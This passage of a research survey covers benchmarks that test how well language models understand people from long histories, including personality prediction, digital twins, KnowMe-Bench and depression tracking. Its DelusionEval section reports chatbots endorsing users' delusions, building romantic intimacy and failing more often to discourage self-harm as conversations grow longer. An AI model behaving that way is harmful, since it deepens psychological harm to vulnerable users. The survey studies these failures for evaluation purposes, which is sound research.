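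Suppose two raters judge the same people's conscientiousness, each from a different conversation, and their ratings correlate at r. This correlation is the reliability of a rating based on one conversation. A standard result in test theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the reliability of a rating based on k conversations:

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r, the reliability of a single conversation, is 0.30 (an invented value), ten conversations give a reliability of 0.81 and twenty give 0.90. A system that drops half of twenty conversations at random therefore loses little reliability. If the question depends on a remark made in only one of the twenty, the same system loses the evidence half the time.

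The formula assumes that the conversations are a fair sample of the person and that the rater's mistakes differ from one conversation to the next. Keeping only the latest conversations breaks the first assumption, since they may all come from a bad month. A model that always mistakes dry humour for coldness breaks the second, and more history will not correct that error.

The evidence for a motive, like the evidence for a single fact, is often in one passage. Nadia, the invented user who turned down a job in Leeds, gave the best clue to her reason in one aside about Sundays with her father. A test that averages questions about traits with questions about motives therefore mixes items that are affected very differently by lost text.

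### Personality from life stories

*Personality Prediction from Life Stories using Language Models* (Hussain, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used interviews in which 1,408 people aged 55 to 64 from the St. Louis area told the story of their adult lives. The transcripts average 2,513 words. The models had to predict each participant's scores on a 240-item questionnaire measuring the Big Five personality traits. The table gives R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. Predicting the average score for everyone gives an R² of 0, and a negative R² means the predictions are worse than that.

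| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, median over separate windows | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole transcript | −0.40 | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| RoBERTa, windows combined by a second network | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

RoBERTa is a small model that reads 512 tokens at a time. In the first row, it predicts a score from each overlapping window separately. In the last row, a second network processes RoBERTa's numerical representations of all the windows in order and assigns each a weight. Llama did worst despite receiving the complete text, so lack of access can't be the reason. The researchers trained it on only about 1,100 people, and it ended up worse than a constant guess, so the training probably failed.

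The second network's weights show which parts of a story its predictions drew on, and in one transcript these parts differed from trait to trait. Removing the most heavily weighted window changed most of the predictions the researchers examined by 5 to 22%, but one agreeableness score fell by 80%. The evidence for a trait can therefore be more concentrated in some people's stories than in others'.

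The R² of 0.52 needs replication. The earlier studies of social media posts that Hussain and colleagues cite reached an R² of at most 0.18, and the gain here came from adding a small network on top of representations that had predicted little by themselves.

### Summaries that already interpret

A summary of a person usually includes the summariser's judgement of them. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), researchers gave a model a person's 20 answers to a Big Five questionnaire and had it predict their answers to other questionnaires. In one condition, the prompt also included a model-written summary, and the paper's example describes the person as "pessimistic and prone to worry". A model that then rates the person as anxious may only be repeating that judgement.

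The summariser's instructions also determine which signs stay in the summary. The memory prompt in *Tailored to you* (2026) calls for fine detail, such as that a user "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" rather than just that the user likes it. Hayashi and Shin asked for headings on preferences, background and concerns. These suit their questions about preferences but leave no obvious place to record how a user treats other people.

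Interpreting a person's history before a model reads it can raise or lower the model's score. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents a dataset for building *digital twins*, which are models that answer as a particular person would. 2,058 people answered 500 questions, and a model predicted their answers to 88 more. GPT-4.1 mini was right 71.7% of the time with a person's full answers and 68.0% with a summary. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), however, a pipeline learned which survey answers matter for which predictions and used this to condense each record. GPT-5.4 nano's score rose from 57.3% to 62.3% in one wave of data and from 55.8% to 62.6% in the other. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) also reports a modest gain over the raw record from a profile that includes inferences. In all these cases, the score with a condensed record measures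 both the interpretation in the record and the model that reads it.

### Predictions that hardly need the person

The twins' score of 71.7% is 88% of the ceiling set by people's own consistency, since participants who answered the same questions twice gave matching answers only about 82% of the time. But the baseline was random guessing, which is easy to beat because many answers are predictable for almost anyone.

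*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) uses a stricter baseline on twins built from the same dataset. Average accuracy was 0.748 with a person's complete data, 0.746 with demographics only and 0.734 with no personal information. The complete data therefore added 1.4 percentage points over no personal information. It also improved the correlation between predicted and actual answers, though the correlation remained modest, so accuracy alone understates its contribution.

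A similar problem affects personality scores. Most people score near the middle of a trait scale, so a model that always predicts the middle makes small errors on average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that many configurations stayed close to these general expectations even when the model had the person's own text.

Richer records can produce better predictions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes agents that Joon Sung Park's team built from interviews. These agents scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, compared with 0.74 for agents given only demographics. A score of 1.0 would mean that an agent matched people's answers as consistently as they repeated their own two weeks later. On OmniBehavior, predictions of a user's next action were also much worse without that user's own history. How much a record helps depends heavily on its contents and on what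 is being predicted.

### KnowMe-Bench

Wu and colleagues designed KnowMe-Bench to test understanding beyond recall, using three book-length autobiographical narratives: Karl Ove Knausgård's *My Struggle*, Elena Ferrante's Neapolitan Novels and Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. Their pipeline split each text into small units with a time, a place and up to five kinds of content (action, dialogue, surroundings, background and inner thoughts). It moved flashbacks to the dates of the remembered events and rewrote everything as a first-person record. The 2,580 questions have three levels, and GPT-4o graded both human and model answers.

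| Level | Example | Experts | Best model, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: facts, times and false premises | What gifts did Nunzia bring the teacher? | 96.5 | 75.4 |
| II: narrative logic | Which sight set off the narrator's memory? | 88.0 | 62.5 |
| III: insight | Why does the narrator imitate Lina's walk? | 83.5 | 22.6 |

The answer to the last question is that the narrator fears inheriting her mother's limp and copies her friend's gait to ward it off.

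Retrieval helped mainly with facts. Giving the four models 50 retrieved passages raised their scores on extracting details by 6.5 to 8.8 points, but their insight scores by only 1.0 to 2.8. A memory system that tracks current facts could even lower scores, since it may record a line like "I liked apples as a child" as a present preference. On the Knausgård text, one such system, Mem0, lowered Qwen3-32B's score on questions about time by 3.5 points.

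#### The size of the gap

The 22.6 is GPT-5-mini's score on one of the two insight tasks when using MemOS, a memory system that keeps a chronological log. It is not the best insight score in the study.

| Model | Text received | Behaviour and feelings | Motives and principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Truncated narrative | 14.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | A-Mem notes | 55.7 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | Truncated narrative | 18.6 | 19.6 |
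| GPT-5-mini | MemOS log | 21.5 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Truncated narrative | 41.6 | 35.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Truncated narrative | 35.4 | 31.2 |

Qwen3-32B with A-Mem averages 48.5 on insight, which narrows the gap to the experts from 61 points to 35. The error at level II is in the opposite direction, because no level II score in the detailed results exceeds 52.9, well below 62.5. The best system at each level, averaged over that level's tasks, trails the experts by about 28, 38 and 35 points. These gaps are large, but they give little support to the idea that insight is uniquely hard for models. No single system achieves all three results, however, and Qwen3-32B with A-Mem scored only about 16 on ordering events and on questions about time.

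A-Mem raised Qwen3-32B's insight scores by 41 and 25 points without changing the model that answered the questions. Either A-Mem's notes supplied evidence that the truncated narrative lacked, or much of the interpretation happened when the system wrote them. In either case, Qwen's score of 14 understates what it can infer about a person.

#### Truncation, memory and the experts' advantage

The models without a memory system received truncated narratives, and an input of 128,000 tokens would hold only 7 to 11% of a complete one. The three experts, with master's-level training in literature or linguistics, could read the whole reconstructed record and consult the original novel. The comparison therefore varies both the reader and the text available. Truncation is probably not the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro, whose window could hold more than half of each narrative, scored below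 Qwen3-32B on extracting details.

The novels are famous, so models may also know the answers already. When Wu and colleagues asked the questions without supplying any text, accuracy on level II was 89.1 with the original names and 33.2 with replacement names. Their sample questions from the released benchmark still mention Nunzia, Don Achille and via Toledo. No system scored above 53 on level II in the main experiment, so it presumably used the replacement names or a harsher scoring method. Anyone using the released questions should check which version they have.

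Without the text, the models scored 0 on the insight questions under both sets of names, which rules out simple recall as the source of their insight scores with the text. The zeros may also reflect a demanding rubric. An answer must capture the core metaphors of the reference answer to get full marks, so a plain and correct account of the girl's fear could lose points. Experts trained in literature are more likely to write answers that score well under this rubric.

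Even if a model had perfect access to the record, the record would still differ from ordinary histories because it spells out the narrator's inner thoughts, which people seldom do in messages to an assistant. The questions on behaviour and feelings come with the passages that support the answer, so models can be tested on that evidence alone. The hardest questions, which experts wrote about motives and principles, have no such annotation and cannot yet be tested this way.

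*EvolvTrip* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoided the length problem by giving models only the current part of the plot. GPT-4o wrote its 2,539 four-option questions about the beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions of characters in 20 novels. The strongest models scored about 71%. GPT-4o had also seen the characters' private thoughts, so some questions may depend on information that the plot does not reveal. Adding short statements of each character's mental states, which GPT-4o had drawn partly from those thoughts, raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 70.7% to 74.4%. Some of DeepSeek-R1's errors therefore probably came from missing evidence, even though the text was short.

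*LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models with near-perfect scores on memory benchmarks fail to keep an accurate understanding of simulated users over many sessions. This fits the view that understanding a user takes more than recall, but a gap between two different benchmarks can't show which step fails.

### Depression across five sessions

Clinicians often care more about whether a client is getting better than about how depressed the client is today. *LONGCOUNSEL-8* (Li, He and Wu, 2026) studies such changes using the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores eight symptoms from 0 to 3 each. The usual cutoff for at least moderate depression is a total of 10, and a change of five points is clinically meaningful. Three language models wrote 7,749 simulated five-session courses of counselling. The researchers fixed the client's score before the model wrote each session,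 so the true changes are known.

The five sessions average between 826 and 989 words each, or about 4,100 to 4,900 words in total, so length is no obstacle for a modern language model. The errors below are in PHQ-8 points.

| Method | Error in a session's score | Error in the change between sessions | Large improvements recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fills in the questionnaire, current session only | 2.98 | 3.08 | 79% |
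| The same, with earlier sessions | 2.96 | 2.71 | 67% |
| Model extracts features, current session only | 3.22 | 3.22 | 78% |
| The same, with earlier sessions | 3.25 | 2.83 | 59% |
| Trained text encoder | 2.59 | 3.06 | 83% |
| Best baseline that ignores the dialogue | 3.90 | 2.48 | — |

Every method estimated scores for individual sessions better than the baseline, but none estimated change as accurately as simply assuming no change. An estimated change is the difference between two estimates, so it carries the errors of both. Most of the variation in scores (77%) is between clients, so a method can do well on single sessions just by distinguishing clients who are generally more depressed from those who are less so. No method detected more than 40% of the times a client crossed the cutoff.

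Adding earlier sessions reduces the error in the estimated change, mainly because the methods predict smaller changes. For the questionnaire method, the standard deviation of the estimated changes dropped from 3.9 to 2.3, while that of the real changes was 3.6. The correlation between estimated and real changes fell from 0.39 to 0.30. For clients who improved by about seven points, the method's average estimate of the improvement fell from 3.4 points to 1.2. Li and colleagues suggest that symptoms described in earlier sessions keep the estimated severity high after the client has recovered.

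Missing text can't explain this failure, because the extra sessions gave the model more evidence but made it worse at noticing recovery. The main doubt is that the clients are simulated and express their symptoms through scripted cues. Real clients may signal improvement more clearly or less clearly.

### When the history changes the model's behaviour

The length of the history can be what an evaluator wants to measure in a conversation with a vulnerable person, whereas in a memory test it interferes with the measurement. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses chat transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, linked to their chatbot use. It selects 589 different conversation histories of up to 20 messages that show 16 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic interest and discouraging self-harm.

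The model under test answers each user message in a history after reading the original transcript up to that point. Its own answers never enter later prompts, so every model responds to the same conversations. GPT-5.1 judges whether each answer shows the behaviour being measured. This method of judging agreed with human labels 77.9% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70.0% of the relevant answers, compared with 30.0% for GPT-4o and 28.0% in the original transcripts.

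#### Adding 350 earlier messages

GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm more often when given more of the same conversation. The rate rose from 30.0% with no extra messages to 41.1% with 350, or about 49,000 words at the average message length in the selected histories. Longer histories also made the model more likely to show delusion-linked behaviour and less likely to discourage violence.

Reading errors are an unlikely cause, because the researchers deliberately chose stretches of conversation that make sense without the earlier messages. Those messages seem to have influenced the answer instead.

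One possible influence is imitation. A model that reads hundreds of replies endorsing a user's delusion may simply continue the pattern. To separate this from length, Moore and colleagues fitted a regression:

chance of the behaviour = α + β₁ × (extra messages / 100) + β₂ × (share of earlier replies with that behaviour / 0.1)

Suppose two answers each follow a conversation in which 30% of the chatbot's earlier replies endorsed a delusion, but one has 200 extra messages before it and the other has none. The regression attributes the typical difference between such answers to length (β₁), because the share of earlier endorsements is the same. With this control, each 100 extra messages raised the rate of relationship-building behaviours, such as declaring affection, by about six percentage points and that of delusional behaviours by about four, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about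 four. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on actively facilitating harm.

Imitation of the same behaviour therefore does not account for the whole change, but the regression does not control for anything else in the conversation. The user's distress may deepen over hundreds of messages, and the chatbot's tone may grow more intimate without meeting the definition of any one behaviour. Replacing the extra messages with unrelated chat of the same length, as in the previous section's replacement experiments, would show how much of the effect comes from length alone.

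The sample also changes between the 30.0% and 41.1% results. At each depth, the researchers kept only answers that had the full number of earlier messages, so only long conversations remain at 350 messages. They plotted the trend on a constant set of conversations for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence. The self-harm histories come from only six people.

#### What evaluators should do about length

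Correcting the score on a test like this for conversation length would remove the finding. A chatbot that responds well after 20 messages and badly after 370 has a real fault, and a benchmark of short conversations would miss it. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer, Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly described difficulty in maintaining safety over the course of a conversation. Results are most useful when they give the rate of each behaviour at several lengths. Moore and colleagues did this only for GPT-5.4, so nobody knows whether their ranking of models would hold with 350 extra messages.

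How the history is delivered to the model matters here too. A summary might drop the intimate tone that influenced the model, or it might record a delusion as a fact about the user and carry it into the next conversation. *DelusionEval* did not include memory systems. When the researchers reran GPT-4o, it showed delusional behaviours in 50.3% of answers, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which came from the same model. They expected a drop because they had selected harmful conversations, but they think system prompts and memory in the original products may also have contributed.

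### Trust in a single session

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 companion agents, each in 20-turn conversations with 500 simulated users in English and in Chinese. Each simulated user hides personal information in three layers. Empathetic replies open the next layer, and judging, lecturing or rushing the user closes it. With the surface layer scored as 0, the middle as 1 and the core as 2, the agents reached an average depth of 0.96 to 1.43. Only about 2% of their turns earned deep trust.

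Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this apparent limit on the agents' social skill is partly a limit of testing one session. The agent receives a user's past as a summary of earlier sessions and has built up no history of its own. The benchmark also scores how well an agent keeps a relationship going across sessions, and that score depends on what the summary contains.

Two other facts weaken the conclusion. In the real conversations used to train the simulator, only 2.28% of turns showed deep disclosure that the AI had earned, so the agents' 2% may be normal. Liu and colleagues also had no human baseline, and a good counsellor might not reach the core in 20 turns either. The comparisons between agents are more reliable, because a second round of judging ranked them almost the same.

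### Which findings have a control for access

Some of these results come with a check that missing or overlooked text was not the cause, and others do not.

| Finding | Control for access | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Models misjudge preferences that a user only implied | Evidence-only condition in Hayashi and Shin's study | Survives: the better model still missed 30% with the evidence in front of it |
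| Methods miss changes in depression | All five sessions are short | Survives for simulated clients |
| More history makes harmful replies more likely | Self-contained histories and a regression on earlier replies | Partly survives: no neutral text of equal length |
| Models fall far behind experts on insight in KnowMe-Bench | A no-text test, which checks only for recall | Untested |
| Agents cannot earn deep trust | None | Untested |

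PsychBench and OmniBehavior varied the context window but never gave a model only the relevant evidence, so their results can't fill the gaps. The persona scores that Behnam and colleagues report for real users can't fill them either, because truncated evidence distorted the reference profiles.

For traits, an evaluator could instead give the model random samples of, say, an eighth, a quarter and a half of the history, then the whole history, and compare the gains in accuracy with those the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If accuracy levels off much earlier than predicted, the model is failing to combine the signs it receives. On KnowMe-Bench, a simpler first step would be to give the experts the same truncated narratives that the models received and see how far their score of 83.5 falls.
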